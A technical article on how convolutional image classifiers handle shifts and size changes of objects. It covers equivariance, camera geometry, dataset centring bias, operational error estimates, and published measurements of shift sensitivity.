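# Robustness of convolutional image classifiers to changes in object position and size

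## How a convolutional classifier treats position and size

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a set of road signs. A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a common type of image classifier. It applies small grids of numbers to every part of the picture. These numbers are set during training, when an automatic process adjusts them using pictures that people have labeled. A classifier is robust to position and size if it still labels an object correctly when the object moves within the frame or covers more or fewer pixels. The convolutional design provides some robustness to position, but much less to size.

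The *Convolutional Neural Networks* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning ranks CNNs alongside the vision transformer as a cornerstone of computer vision. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates every list with a weighted mixture of the others. It mixes information between patches without sliding small filters over them, so comparing it with a CNN helps show how much of the CNN's behaviour comes from convolution.

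### One image through a small network

A greyscale image of a handwritten 4, 28 pixels high and 28 wide, is stored as a grid of 784 brightness values. In this example, the network's first layer has eight filters, or kernels, which are small grids of weights, each 3 × 3. The layer places a filter over a 3 × 3 patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, and adds the nine products and a constant, the bias. It then moves the filter by one pixel and repeats the calculation. The results form a feature map, a grid in which large values mark the places where the image resembles the filter's pattern. One filter may respond to upright strokes and another to corners, but nobody chooses these patterns by hand. Finally, the layer replaces every negative value with zero, a step called ReLU (rectified linear unit).

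At the edge of the image, the filter would extend past the image, so padding adds a border of extra values, usually zeros. A border one pixel wide keeps the feature maps the same size as the image.

A pooling layer then reduces each small block of a feature map to a single value. Max pooling keeps the largest value in the block. The stride is the step by which a block or filter moves. With 2 × 2 blocks and a stride of 2, a 28 × 28 map shrinks to 14 × 14. Any stride above 1 is a form of subsampling, because the layer keeps results for only some positions. Max pooling also makes the network slightly more tolerant of shifts, because the maximum stays the same when the strongest response moves by one pixel within its block.

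A second convolutional layer applies 16 filters to the eight pooled maps. Each filter spans all eight maps, so it has 3 × 3 × 8 = 72 weights. Another round of pooling reduces the resulting 16 maps to 7 × 7. Each value in these maps depends on a 10 × 10 region of the original picture, called its receptive field.

| Stage | Output | Receptive field of one value |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 28 × 28 | 1 × 1 |
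| Convolution, 8 filters of 3 × 3 | 8 maps of 28 × 28 | 3 × 3 |
| Max pooling, stride 2 | 8 maps of 14 × 14 | 4 × 4 |
| Convolution, 16 filters of 3 × 3 | 16 maps of 14 × 14 | 8 × 8 |
| Max pooling, stride 2 | 16 maps of 7 × 7 | 10 × 10 |
| Global average pooling | 16 numbers | whole image |
| Fully connected layer | 10 scores | whole image |

The network must then turn its maps into ten scores, one for each digit, and the method it uses strongly affects how it handles shifts. An older design feeds all 16 × 7 × 7 = 784 values straight into a fully connected layer, in which each score has its own weight for every value, for a total of 7,840 weights. The weight for a stroke at the top left is therefore unrelated to the weight for the same stroke at the bottom right. The design in the table first applies global average pooling, which replaces each map with its average. This leaves 16 numbers,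 so the fully connected layer needs only 160 weights. A map's average does not depend on where its large values lie.

### Equivariance and invariance

Write x for an image, T for a transformation of it such as a shift, and f for whatever the network, or one layer of it, computes. The operation f is equivariant to T if

f(Tx) = T f(x),

so that transforming the input transforms the output in the matching way. It is invariant to T if

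f(Tx) = f(x),

so that transforming the input changes nothing. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a concrete case of the first: shift an image by two pixels, and the detections in the feature map move by exactly two pixels as well. A classifier needs the second property, since a 4 is a 4 anywhere. As *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) notes, equivariance is what one wants where the output ought to move with the input, as when a program traces an object's outline.

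A signal of eight numbers is enough to show how the two are related. The convolutional layer applies the filter (−1, 2, −1), which responds to a narrow spike, with a stride of 1 and zeros beyond both ends of the signal. It then adds a bias of −1 and sets negative values to zero.

| | Signal | After the filter | After bias and ReLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 −1 2 −1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0.125 |
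| Shifted by two | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 −1 2 −1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0.125 |
| Doubled in size | 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 −1 1 1 −1 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |

In the second row the spike has moved two places, and so has the response. Shifting and then filtering gives the same result as filtering and then shifting, so the two operations commute. This holds in general because the filter computes y(i) = Σₖ w(k) x(i + k), with the same weights w at every position i. Shifting the input by d places replaces x(i + k) with x(i + k − d), so the sum becomes y(i − d), the old output moved by d. Bias and ReLU act on each value separately, so they preserve this property. The argument depends on the weights being the same everywhere. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, accordingly describes CNNs as the subset of fully connected networks that satisfy translation equivariance.

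Averaging a convolutional layer's output over all positions turns equivariance into invariance. Shifting the input moves the output values without changing them, so their average stays the same. Azulay and Weiss (2018) state in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that if every stride in a CNN is 1 and global pooling follows, the network is guaranteed to give the same output for a pattern and its shifted copy, even if nothing like the pattern occurred in training.

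The guarantee holds only if the pattern stays clear of the border or the shift is cyclic, so that pixels leaving on one side re-enter on the other. The strides must also be 1, because subsampling breaks the equality for most shifts. Recent papers still get this wrong. For example, *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) calls pooling "equivariant by nature". This is true for every whole-pixel shift only if the pooling has a stride of 1, and pooling layers usually have a larger stride. The small network above has two such layers, so it lacks the guarantee despite its global average.

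Another limit remains even when all strides are 1. McGreivy and Hakim (2022), in *Convolutional layers are equivariant to discrete shifts but not continuous translations*, point out that the proof covers moves by whole pixels, while objects in front of a camera can move by any distance. In their example, a camera with four pixels records a sharp edge between dark and light as (0, 0, 1, 1). The layer doubles the difference between neighbouring pixels, subtracts 1 and sets negative values to zero, so it gives a response of 1 at the edge. If the scene moves by half a pixel, one pixel straddles the edge and records the average, and the image becomes (0, 0, 0.5, 1). The single jump of 1 is now two jumps of 0.5, each of which yields 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the edge no longer appears in the output.

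The problem arises when the scene is converted to pixels, which discards information that later layers generally cannot restore. This loss matters more for sharp edges than for brightness that changes slowly across many pixels. McGreivy and Hakim propose using "shift" for whole-pixel movement and "translation" for continuous movement, but most authors use the words interchangeably, so "whole-pixel" and "sub-pixel" are less ambiguous.

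### Why size is different

The third row of the table shows the same spike at twice the size, made by repeating each of the first four values. An operation equivariant to resizing would give the original output at twice the size, 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0. The layer outputs all zeros because its filter matches a spike one pixel wide with lower values on both sides. Each pixel of the wider spike has an equally bright neighbour, which lowers the response to the threshold.

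In *Just a Matter of Scale?*, Altstidl, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) make the same point in two dimensions with a filter that detects a small plus sign. The filter still detects the plus after it shifts, but not after it doubles in size. They describe convolution as a brute-force search that tries the pattern at every horizontal and vertical position, but at only one size. A CNN therefore has to learn different filters for different sizes, which it can do only if the training data includes those sizes.

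*Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) states an exact rule for resizing. Filtering a shrunken image gives the same result, up to a constant factor, as filtering the original image with an enlarged filter and then shrinking the output. In the one-dimensional example, the widened filter (−1, −1, 2, 2, −1, −1) gives a response of 4 where it lines up with the doubled spike. An ordinary convolutional layer has no such second filter unless it happens to learn one. Even if the layer produced the enlarged output, global averaging would not remove the effect of size as it does the effect of position. The average would be 0.25 instead of 0.125, because a larger object fills more of the map.

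### Full and partial invariance

Whether a classifier is invariant also depends on the images considered. Azulay and Weiss call a system fully translation invariant if it gives the same output for any pattern and a translated version of it. Their example is a classifier that uses only the image's power spectrum, which records how much coarse and fine detail the image contains but not where that detail lies. A partially invariant system gives the same output only for patterns that occurred in training or resemble ones that did, and their translated versions. Their example is a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that decides by comparing an image with stored training examples. When trained on shifted copies, it is invariant to shifts of the training patterns, but not necessarily of others.

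What a test can show about invariance depends on where the invariance comes from. If it follows from the architecture, it holds for any image. If it is learned from training data, which according to Azulay and Weiss teach only partial invariance, a good result on images that resemble the training data is little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

### The neocognitron and the belief in built-in invariance

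The idea that a layered network could disregard position goes back to Kunihiko Fukushima, whose *Neocognitron* (1980) described a network modelled on the visual cortex. Its cells were arranged in planes, and all the cells in a plane applied the same input weights at different positions, much like a modern filter producing a feature map. Each plane of these "S-cells" fed a plane of "C-cells" through connections with fixed weights. A C-cell responded strongly whenever at least one S-cell in its area did, so a small shift in the pattern made no difference to it. The network built up this tolerance gradually over three such pairs of layers, on grids that shrank from 16 × 16 cells to a single cell.

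Fukushima claimed that the final response was "not affected by the pattern's position at all", nor by a small change in the pattern's shape or size. The evidence came from a computer simulation with a 16 × 16 input. Fukushima presented the digits 0 to 4 to the network 20 times each, at random positions, until each digit activated only one output cell. The network then responded correctly to displaced, distorted and noisy versions of those digits. It also worked with ten digits, but small changes in the parameters or in how the digits were presented had a critical effect.

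These tests were modest for such a general claim. Every test pattern was a version of a digit used in training, and the digits had already appeared at different positions during training, so the simulation could not separate invariance due to the architecture from invariance due to the examples. Fukushima remarked that presenting the digits at one fixed position would have worked as well and made learning easier, but reported the result only for random positions. Fukushima claimed invariance only to slight changes in size.

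Later writers often left out such limits. *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Biscione and Bowers, 2020) cites works from 1980 onwards that present CNNs as less susceptible to shifts, scaling and small deformations. *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kauderer-Abrams, 2018) reports a "widespread consensus" that CNNs can learn translation-invariant representations, but no settled account of how. Counterexamples were available throughout this period. *Shift Invariance*, LeCun's web demonstration of the digit-reading network LeNet-5, shows a "4" that the network no longer recognises once it has moved too far down.

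Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, quote a 2018 statement by Marcus that convolution makes networks "innately capture" translational invariance. They trace this belief to two confusions. The first is between equivariance and invariance. The second is assuming that a network that recognises dogs all over the frame must be innately invariant, when its training data may have included dogs all over the frame. The harder test is whether a network that learns an object at one position can then recognise it at others, an ability they call online invariance.

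To isolate this, they resized objects to 50 × 50 pixels, placed them all at the left edge of a black 224 × 224 canvas, and trained several well-known networks until each scored at least 95% there. They then tested the networks with the same objects placed anywhere on the canvas. Among the networks without earlier training on other images, AlexNet and VGG16, which both end in large fully connected layers, fell to chance, while VGG16 with global average pooling reached 98%. One would expect this from the small network above, because a fully connected layer has separate weights for each position, and training at one position does little to set the weights for the others.

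ResNet-50 failed the test even though it includes global average pooling, and its accuracy varied across the canvas in a checkerboard pattern. Biscione and Bowers could not fully explain the failure, but they note that researchers generally attribute such patterns to striding.

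## Describing how position and size will vary in use

A classifier's weakness at some positions or sizes matters only if objects will appear at them in use. Before testing the classifier, its builder should write down which positions and sizes to expect, and how often. Safety engineers include this in the operational design domain, the written description of the conditions in which a system has to work. Most of the range of positions and sizes can be calculated with simple geometry.

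### From distance to pixels

The pinhole model treats a camera as a single point through which all the light passes. Light from the top and bottom of an object crosses at that point and forms two similar triangles. One reaches out to the object, which has height H and stands at distance Z. The other reaches back to the image, which has height h and lies at a distance f, the focal length. The proportions match, so h/f = H/Z, or

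h = fH/Z.

When f is in pixels and H and Z are in metres, h is in pixels. The model ignores lens distortion, which usually increases towards the edges of the image, so its results are approximate.

The focal length in pixels is half the image height divided by the tangent of half the vertical field of view. For *Pedestrian Detection* (2011), Dollár, Wojek and colleagues filmed Los Angeles traffic from a car, using a 640 × 480 pixel camera with a 27-degree vertical field of view. Its focal length is 240 / tan(13.5°), or about 1,000 pixels. The table applies the formula to a person 1.7 m tall whose width is 0.41 times their height, the typical ratio in the paper's data.

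| Distance | Height in the image | Share of image area | Height after shrinking the image to 224 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 170 pixels | 3.9% | 79 pixels |
| 50 m | 34 pixels | 0.15% | 16 pixels |
| 100 m | 17 pixels | 0.04% | 8 pixels |

Because an object's height in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, evenly spread distances produce more small sizes than large ones. If people are equally likely to stand anywhere between 10 m and 100 m away, 56% of them will be less than 34 pixels tall, although those heights cover only a ninth of the range from 17 to 170 pixels.

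The distribution of object positions and sizes in real scenes has to be measured from recordings. Dollár and colleagues labelled 350,000 boxes around pedestrians and found a median height of 48 pixels, with 69% of the boxes between 30 and 80 pixels tall. Most pedestrians appeared in a narrow horizontal band across the middle of the image, because the camera and the people were on roughly the same ground plane.

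They also worked out which sizes matter most for safety. For a car travelling at 55 km/h, a person 1.8 m tall who appears 80 pixels high is 1.5 seconds away, while one who appears 30 pixels high is 4 seconds away. A driver warned at 80 pixels may have too little time to react, yet most pedestrian detectors of that period were designed for people at least 80 pixels high. A description of use should therefore record how serious an error would be at each size, as well as how common each size is.

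### What moves or resizes an object

Several things besides the object's distance change its position or size in the network's input. The examples below again use a focal length of 1,000 pixels, except the one in which the lens changes.

| Cause | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object moves sideways by X | Shift of fX/Z | Walking at 1.5 m/s, 50 m away: 30 pixels per second |
| Camera rotates by a small angle θ | Shift of about f tan θ, at any distance | 0.05 degrees: 0.9 pixels |
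| Camera sits higher by ΔH | Shift of fΔH/Z | 0.76 m: 76 pixels at 10 m, 15 at 50 m |
| Detector misplaces its box by e pixels | Shift of e times the crop's enlargement | 1 pixel, with a 34-pixel box enlarged to 224: 6.6 pixels |
| New lens with a narrower field of view | Enlargement by the ratio of the focal lengths | From 60 to 40 degrees: 1.6 times |

Vibration can be enough to cause a rotation of 0.05 degrees, because a bracket 10 cm long tilts that far when one end moves by less than a tenth of a millimetre. The resulting shift is not a whole number of pixels, so even a network with a stride of 1 throughout is not guaranteed to be robust to it.

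Recorded data may not show all the camera movement that occurs in use. Dollár and colleagues note small differences in camera position because they mounted the camera repeatedly, and they stabilised the video digitally to remove the pitching of the car. If a classifier will receive raw frames, positions measured in stabilised video understate how much object positions will vary.

Changing a camera's mounting height shifts nearby objects in the image much further than distant ones, but barely changes their sizes. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects programs that locate objects in three dimensions from one image. They trained one such program, GUP Net, on simulated driving scenes filmed from car height, then tested it with the camera raised by 0.76 m. Its average precision, a score that falls with both missed and false detections, dropped from 76% to 41%.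 Most of the loss came from misjudged distances, since supplying the true distances raised the score to 76% at the new height and 83% at the old one. An image classifier does not estimate distance, so the 35-point drop does not predict how much its performance would fall, but the same camera change would shift objects in its images by the same number of pixels.

Many systems first run a detector that draws a box around each object, then enlarge the boxed area for the classifier. This evens out the differences in size due to distance, but it magnifies the detector's errors, most of all for small objects. A one-pixel error becomes a shift of 6.6 pixels for the person at 50 m and 1.3 pixels for the person at 10 m. A box that is 10% too large makes the object about 9% smaller in the classifier's input. Enlarging the area also cannot restore detail that the camera did not record.

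*Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) shows that when every image is resized to a fixed input size, an object's size in input pixels depends on its real size, its distance and the camera's field of view, but not on the original number of pixels. Doubling the sensor's resolution while keeping the same field of view therefore leaves the object's input size unchanged.

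Touvron and colleagues also found that objects appear at different sizes in standard training and testing. Training commonly cuts a random part out of each photograph, with sides from 28% to 100% of the original, and resizes it to the network's input. Testing uses a large central crop instead. The same object therefore appears in testing at 0.80 times its training size on average, and at about a third of it in the extreme case. This difference exists even when the camera stays the same, so a fair comparison of object sizes has to measure them in the pixels that enter the network.

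### A written specification for drone detection

In *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024) used such a description to define a dataset. Their system uses a camera to detect drones entering sensitive areas. Domain experts first described the task in physical terms, including intruders 0.5 to 1 m in size and a detection range of up to 800 m. From this description, the team required object sizes in the images to be between 20 and 400 square pixels, with 95% at or below 100 square pixels, and positions to be uniformly distributed along both axes.

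The system also has a radar that would normally keep the intruder near the centre of the image by pointing the camera at it. The team decided not to rely on this, because a program designed for drones in the centre might miss one elsewhere.

One team checked its images of drones against the specification and found that 70% of the objects lay in a very narrow central area, although real intruders often enter from the side. The team extended each image with background on all sides and cropped a 640 × 640 window at a random position around the drone, which moved the drone within the frame without resizing it. This and other additions more than tripled the size of the dataset.

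The team judged the sizes compliant because almost 95% of the boxes were smaller than 100 × 100 pixels. But a box of that size has an area of 10,000 square pixels, and the specification's limit is 100. The team probably meant side length, but the check does not establish compliance with the condition as written. A specification should define "size" as height, side length or area, and state whether it applies before or after resizing.

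A uniform distribution of positions suits objects that can appear anywhere in the image, but it would poorly describe pedestrians seen from a car, who appear within a narrow band of the image.

### What the training set contains

Most public image collections consist of pictures that people framed deliberately, with the subject in the middle and fairly large, a tendency known as photographer's bias. Azulay and Weiss measured it in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs widely used to train and test classifiers. For one category, the Tibetan terrier, they marked the dogs' eyes by hand, using the position of the eyes to locate the face and the distance between them to estimate its size. Almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face.

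Azulay and Weiss ran chi-squared tests, which measure how far observed counts differ from expected ones, on all ImageNet categories. They concluded that the dataset is "extremely biased" in the sizes and locations of its objects. A network can reach zero training error on such pictures even if it can handle only the narrow range of positions and sizes they contain.

*Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025), a newer audit, used the boxes that annotators had drawn around ImageNet objects to give each class two scores, one for how close its objects lie to the centre and one for the share of the image that their boxes cover. Most classes were highly centred, the boxes covered about half the image on average, and objects rarely appeared in the corners. However, "volleyball" had the least centred objects and "balance beam" the smallest, so an average over the whole dataset can hide a class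 with unusual sizes.

These scores are for the validation images, which all have boxes, whereas only some of the training images do. A box also includes some background, so the objects cover less than half the image. Even so, they are much larger than in the street scene. A square box covering half of a 224 × 224 input is about 158 pixels high, while the person in the first table is 79 pixels high at 10 m and 8 at 100 m.

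Object detection datasets do not necessarily fill this gap. *HiddenObjects* (Schouten, Siglidis and colleagues, 2026) compared several and found that objects were concentrated near the centre in COCO, VOC 2012 and ImageNet's detection set. In VOC 2012 and the ImageNet set, most objects covered between 10% and 100% of the image, whereas the person at 10 m covers 3.9%.

*Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021) points out that the bias toward centered objects is easy to compute when a dataset has boxes or outlines, but hard to measure when it has only class labels. In that case, a builder can draw boxes on a random sample of the training images and on a sample of recordings from the intended camera. After running each sample through its own preprocessing, the builder can compare histograms of object size and position to find conditions that are common in use but rare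 in training.

### Estimating the error rate in use

Suppose the builder divides the images into groups, such as ranges of object size. Let err(g) be the error rate in group g, and P(g) the share of images in use that belong to it. The overall error rate in use is then

R = Σ P(g) err(g), summed over all groups g.

A classifier might misclassify 5% of objects at familiar sizes and 30% of small ones. If 95% of the objects have familiar sizes and 5% are small, its overall error rate is R = 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 6.25%. If the mix in use is 60% familiar and 40% small, the same classifier's error rate more than doubles, to R = 0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 30% = 15%.

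In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) used a finer version of the same sum. They divided all possible inputs into small cells and weighted the error in each cell by the probability that an input in use falls there. Software engineers call this distribution of inputs the operational profile. Ordinary test error has the same form, except that the weights come from the test set. Zhao and colleagues warn that datasets often differ from the inputs seen in use, because developers tend to collect balanced data, especially when they do not yet know what inputs the system will receive.

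A builder who knows the error rate for each group but is unsure of the mix can still put a limit on how much the overall error will change. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) proves that this change is at most the share of cases that moves between groups, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest group error. In the example, 35% of cases move and the gap is 25 points, so the limit is 8.75 points. The error rises by exactly that amount, from 6.25% to 15%, because the limit is always reached when there are only two groups.

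All these calculations assume that err(g) is the same in use as on the test data. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) states that this requires the images and labels within each group to follow the same distribution in both settings, so that only the groups' shares differ. Broad groups easily violate this condition. If "small" means under 30 pixels, most small objects may be 25 pixels in the test images but 12 in real scenes. Distant objects may also appear in haze that the test images lack, which grouping by size doesn't account for.

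*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) describes how to estimate the new mix without labelling images from use. The builder writes simple rules that sort images into groups, applies them to labelled test images and unlabelled images from use, and reweights the test results to match the mix in use. In the paper's experiments on text and images, the estimates were up to three times as accurate as those from standard reweighting methods. The method requires that every relevant group in use also occurs in the test data, and that the same image would have the same label in both settings. The estimate is biased if another property that affects errors has changed and no rule captures it.

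Sampling error is also a problem, because groups that are more common in use than in the test set often have few test images. If 5% of 1,000 test images show small objects, the 30% error rate for small objects is based on only 50 images and has a standard error of about 6.5 points. If small objects make up 40% of cases in use, the estimated overall error rate of 15% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be 10% or 20%. Testing 500 small objects instead of 50 would reduce the standard error of the overall rate to about 0.9 points.

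## Measuring sensitivity to shifts

A shift test gives a classifier two versions of an image that differ mainly in where the content lies, then checks whether the output changes. The basic test needs no correct labels, so a builder can run it on unlabelled recordings from the intended camera. It has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of images like those expected in use, and apply the same preprocessing as in use.
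2. Choose a set of allowed shifts, measured in pixels of the network's input. Include shifts of one or two pixels even if objects will usually move further.
3. Make the shifted copies.
4. Run the classifier on every copy and record its label and probabilities.
5. Calculate the measures below for all images together and for each range of object sizes, with a confidence interval for each result.

The shifts should not all be multiples of the same large number. A CNN that subsamples by 32 overall can be unusually stable when the content moves by exactly 32 pixels, as can a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches when the content moves by 16.

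### Ways to shift an image

Researchers use four main methods, and each changes something besides position.

| Method | Procedure | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Crop shift | Move a crop window over a larger image | Some content leaves at one edge and new content enters at the other |
| Embedding in black | Shrink the image, paste it on a black canvas and move it | The object is smaller and has an artificial border |
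| Embedding with inpainting | Do the same, but fill the canvas with averages of nearby pixels | The object is smaller and has blurry, artificial surroundings |
| Cyclic shift | Move the image so that pixels leaving one side re-enter on the other | Opposite edges meet in a seam, which may cut through an object |

A crop shift most closely matches a small camera rotation. Its main weakness is that the object may leave the frame. Shifman and Weiss (2024) avoided this in *Lost in Translation* by using only images whose main object stays fully visible in every crop.

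The size of a "one-pixel" shift in the network's input also depends on whether the image is cropped or resized first. Azulay and Weiss cut a square from the original photograph, moved the square by one pixel and then resized it to 224 × 224. If the square is 448 pixels wide, the content moves by only half a pixel in the input. Shifman and Weiss resized the image to 256 × 256 first and then moved a 224 × 224 crop by one pixel, so the content moves by exactly one pixel in the input.

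Embedding keeps the whole picture in both copies, so missing content cannot explain a change in the classifier's output. But Azulay and Weiss shrank each picture's shorter side to 100 pixels, which makes objects much smaller than in most training images. Their embedding results therefore apply to shifts of unusually small objects.

Cyclic shifts are a good way to check that a network designed to be invariant works as intended, but no camera produces them.

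Shifting an image by a fraction of a pixel requires estimating the brightness between pixels. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, slightly blurs the image, so comparing the original with a copy shifted by half a pixel tests the classifier's sensitivity to blur as well as to movement. Comparing copies shifted by a quarter and three quarters of a pixel avoids this problem because interpolation blurs both equally.

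### Measures of changed labels

Let x₁, …, x_N be the test images and T_δ a shift by δ. Write c(x) for the classifier's top-1 label, the class with the highest probability, and p_k(x) for the probability of class k. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Azulay and Weiss used two measures, each with one shift per image:

P(top-1 change) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[c(T_δ xᵢ) ≠ c(xᵢ)]

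Mean absolute change = (1/N) Σᵢ |p_k(T_δ xᵢ) − p_k(xᵢ)|, where k = c(xᵢ)

The mean absolute change in the top class's probability helps show whether label changes come only from near-ties. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 can change the label, but so can a fall from 0.9 to 0.1, which is a much larger failure.

Shifman and Weiss used two measures that cover a whole set D of allowed shifts:

Consistency = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/|D|) Σ_δ 1[c(T_δ xᵢ) = c(xᵢ)]

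Worst-case shift robustness = (1/N) Σᵢ min_δ 1[c(T_δ xᵢ) = c(xᵢ)]

Consistency averages over the shifts, whereas worst-case robustness counts an image only if no shift in D changes its label. Suppose a test uses 100 images and the eight one-pixel shifts, including diagonal ones. If 40 images each change label under one shift, 40 of the 800 shifted copies change, so consistency is 95% and worst-case robustness is 60%. If instead five images change label under all eight shifts, both measures are 95%.

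Consistency better indicates how often a single random shift will change the classifier's answer. Worst-case robustness matters more when an object passes through many positions and one wrong answer could cause harm. Worst-case robustness cannot increase as D grows, so a reported result means little unless it specifies which shifts were allowed.

Neither measure tests whether the labels are correct, so a classifier that always answers "cat" scores 100% on both. Worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every allowed shift. Average accuracy after a shift is less informative, because images that become correct offset images that become wrong. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* gives an average relative loss of 0.09 for standard ImageNet networks under shifts, but readers cannot tell from this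 average how many individual answers changed.

### Changed labels and changed representations

A classifier's last layer takes as input a list of numbers that describes the image, called the representation. The representation can change considerably while the label stays the same. This matters when another program uses the representation, for example to search for similar images, but not when people use only the label.

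Shifman and Weiss tested this by searching 1,300 images of the same class for the one whose representation was closest to the test image's. They counted a change whenever the shifted copy had a different closest image. This is a strict test, because if two images are almost equally close, a tiny change in the representation can change which one is closest.

Lee, Yang and Wang (2020), in *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, measured sensitivity to shifts with cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. They cut out 200 objects and placed each one, at two sizes, at every possible position on a white 224 × 224 canvas, producing 6.5 million images. For ResNet-50, they compared the class scores, before conversion to probabilities, with the scores for the centred object. The average similarity was 0.96 for objects 125 pixels wide.

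A simple linear classifier could still tell from the same scores whether the object was in the left or right half of the canvas, with 99% accuracy, so a high similarity is weak evidence that a network has discarded position. A baseline makes such measurements easier to interpret. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), which tested models that answer questions about images, reported an average internal drift of 0.033 under translation and 0.314 in a control comparison.

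### One-pixel shifts in older networks

Azulay and Weiss tested six pretrained networks on 1,000 random ImageNet images. They moved each image by one pixel and recorded the effect, without searching for harmful shifts. The table gives their results for five of the networks, three from the PyTorch software library and two from Keras.

| Network | Label changes, crop | Label changes, black canvas | Mean absolute change, crop | Mean absolute change, black canvas |
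|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% | 0.038 | 0.060 |
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% | 0.040 | 0.086 |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% | 0.058 | 0.093 |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% | 0.045 | 0.079 |

The often-quoted figure of 30% comes from small embedded images. When Azulay and Weiss made the embedded image about 220 pixels wide, close to the input size of most of the networks, a one-pixel change altered the label only about 10% of the time. The two versions of ResNet50 also differ in their sensitivity to crop shifts by a factor of more than two, although they share an architecture. Builders should therefore test the trained network they will use rather than rely on published results for its architecture.

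Sensitivity also depended on how typical an image was. Azulay and Weiss measured typicality by comparing each test image's representation with those of its ten most similar training images. The chance of a label change was close to zero for the most typical images and approached 30% for the least typical, even though all these images were ordinary crops.

This result does not prove that rarity itself causes the sensitivity. Unusual images may also be harder to classify, and Azulay and Weiss found that low confidence predicts sensitivity too, though apparently less well than typicality does.

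### Newer networks under crop shifts

Shifman and Weiss tested newer networks on 1,000 ImageNet images. They used a small (T) and a large (L) version of ConvNeXt, a more recent CNN design. OpenCLIP was trained on two billion image-caption pairs, and DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained on a large collection of unlabeled images. AFC is a CNN designed to be invariant to cyclic shifts.

| Model | Accuracy | Label consistency, 1 pixel | Worst-case label robustness, 1 pixel | Worst-case label robustness, up to 9 pixels | Same nearest image under the worst 1-pixel shift |
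|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.7% | 94.5% | 86.5% | 69.8% | 46.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% | 96.1% | 89.8% | 75.2% | 59.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 97.9% | 94.4% | 85.7% | 65.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 94.4% | 85.4% | 65.3% | 57.0% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 97.6% | 93.5% | 84.2% | 62.4% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 99.1% | 97.3% | 87.7% | 89.8% |

The paper's main claim is that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation of about 40% of images in models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2. That figure measures how often the worst one-pixel shift changes the nearest image. For DINOv2, the worst one-pixel shift changes the nearest image in 37.6% of cases and the label in 6.5%, while a random one-pixel shift changes the nearest image in 15.2% and the label in 2.4%.

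Large training sets do not guarantee that a model's predicted label stays the same when the image shifts. ConvNeXt-L, trained only on ImageNet, is slightly more consistent than DINOv2, and OpenCLIP is no more consistent than ResNet50. But the comparison with OpenCLIP is imperfect because Shifman and Weiss measured its accuracy by comparing images with labelled examples, while the other models in the table used a trained linear classifier.

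AFC's consistency depends on the type of shift. It is 100% consistent under cyclic shifts of whole pixels, but at least one one-pixel crop shift changes the label for 2.7% of images and the nearest image for 10.2%. Shifman and Weiss also propose stabilising existing networks by choosing the crop at inference, which a later section covers.

Allowing shifts of up to nine pixels lowers DINOv2's worst-case robustness from 93.5% to 84.2%, but its consistency only from 97.6% to 95.9%. Larger shifts are only a little more harmful on average. Worst-case robustness falls further because a single failure counts against an image, and there are 360 possible shifts instead of eight.

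### Searching for the worst case

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues combined shifts with rotations. For ImageNet, they allowed shifts of up to 24 pixels in each direction on a 299 × 299 image and rotations of up to 30 degrees. They tried all 775 combinations of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles on each image. The table shows the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50.

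| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 76.0% |
| One random shift and rotation | 63.4% |
| Worst of 10 random combinations | 47.8% |
| Worst of all 775 combinations | 31.4% |
| One random shift, no rotation | 73.2% |
| Worst of 25 shifts, no rotation | 60.4% |

The drop from 76% to 31% is mostly due to rotation, so it does not measure sensitivity to shifts. Shifts alone lowered accuracy to 60%, which means that at least one tested shift caused an error on about a fifth of the images originally classified correctly. The true fraction may be higher, because the search tested only 25 shifts, spaced 12 pixels apart.

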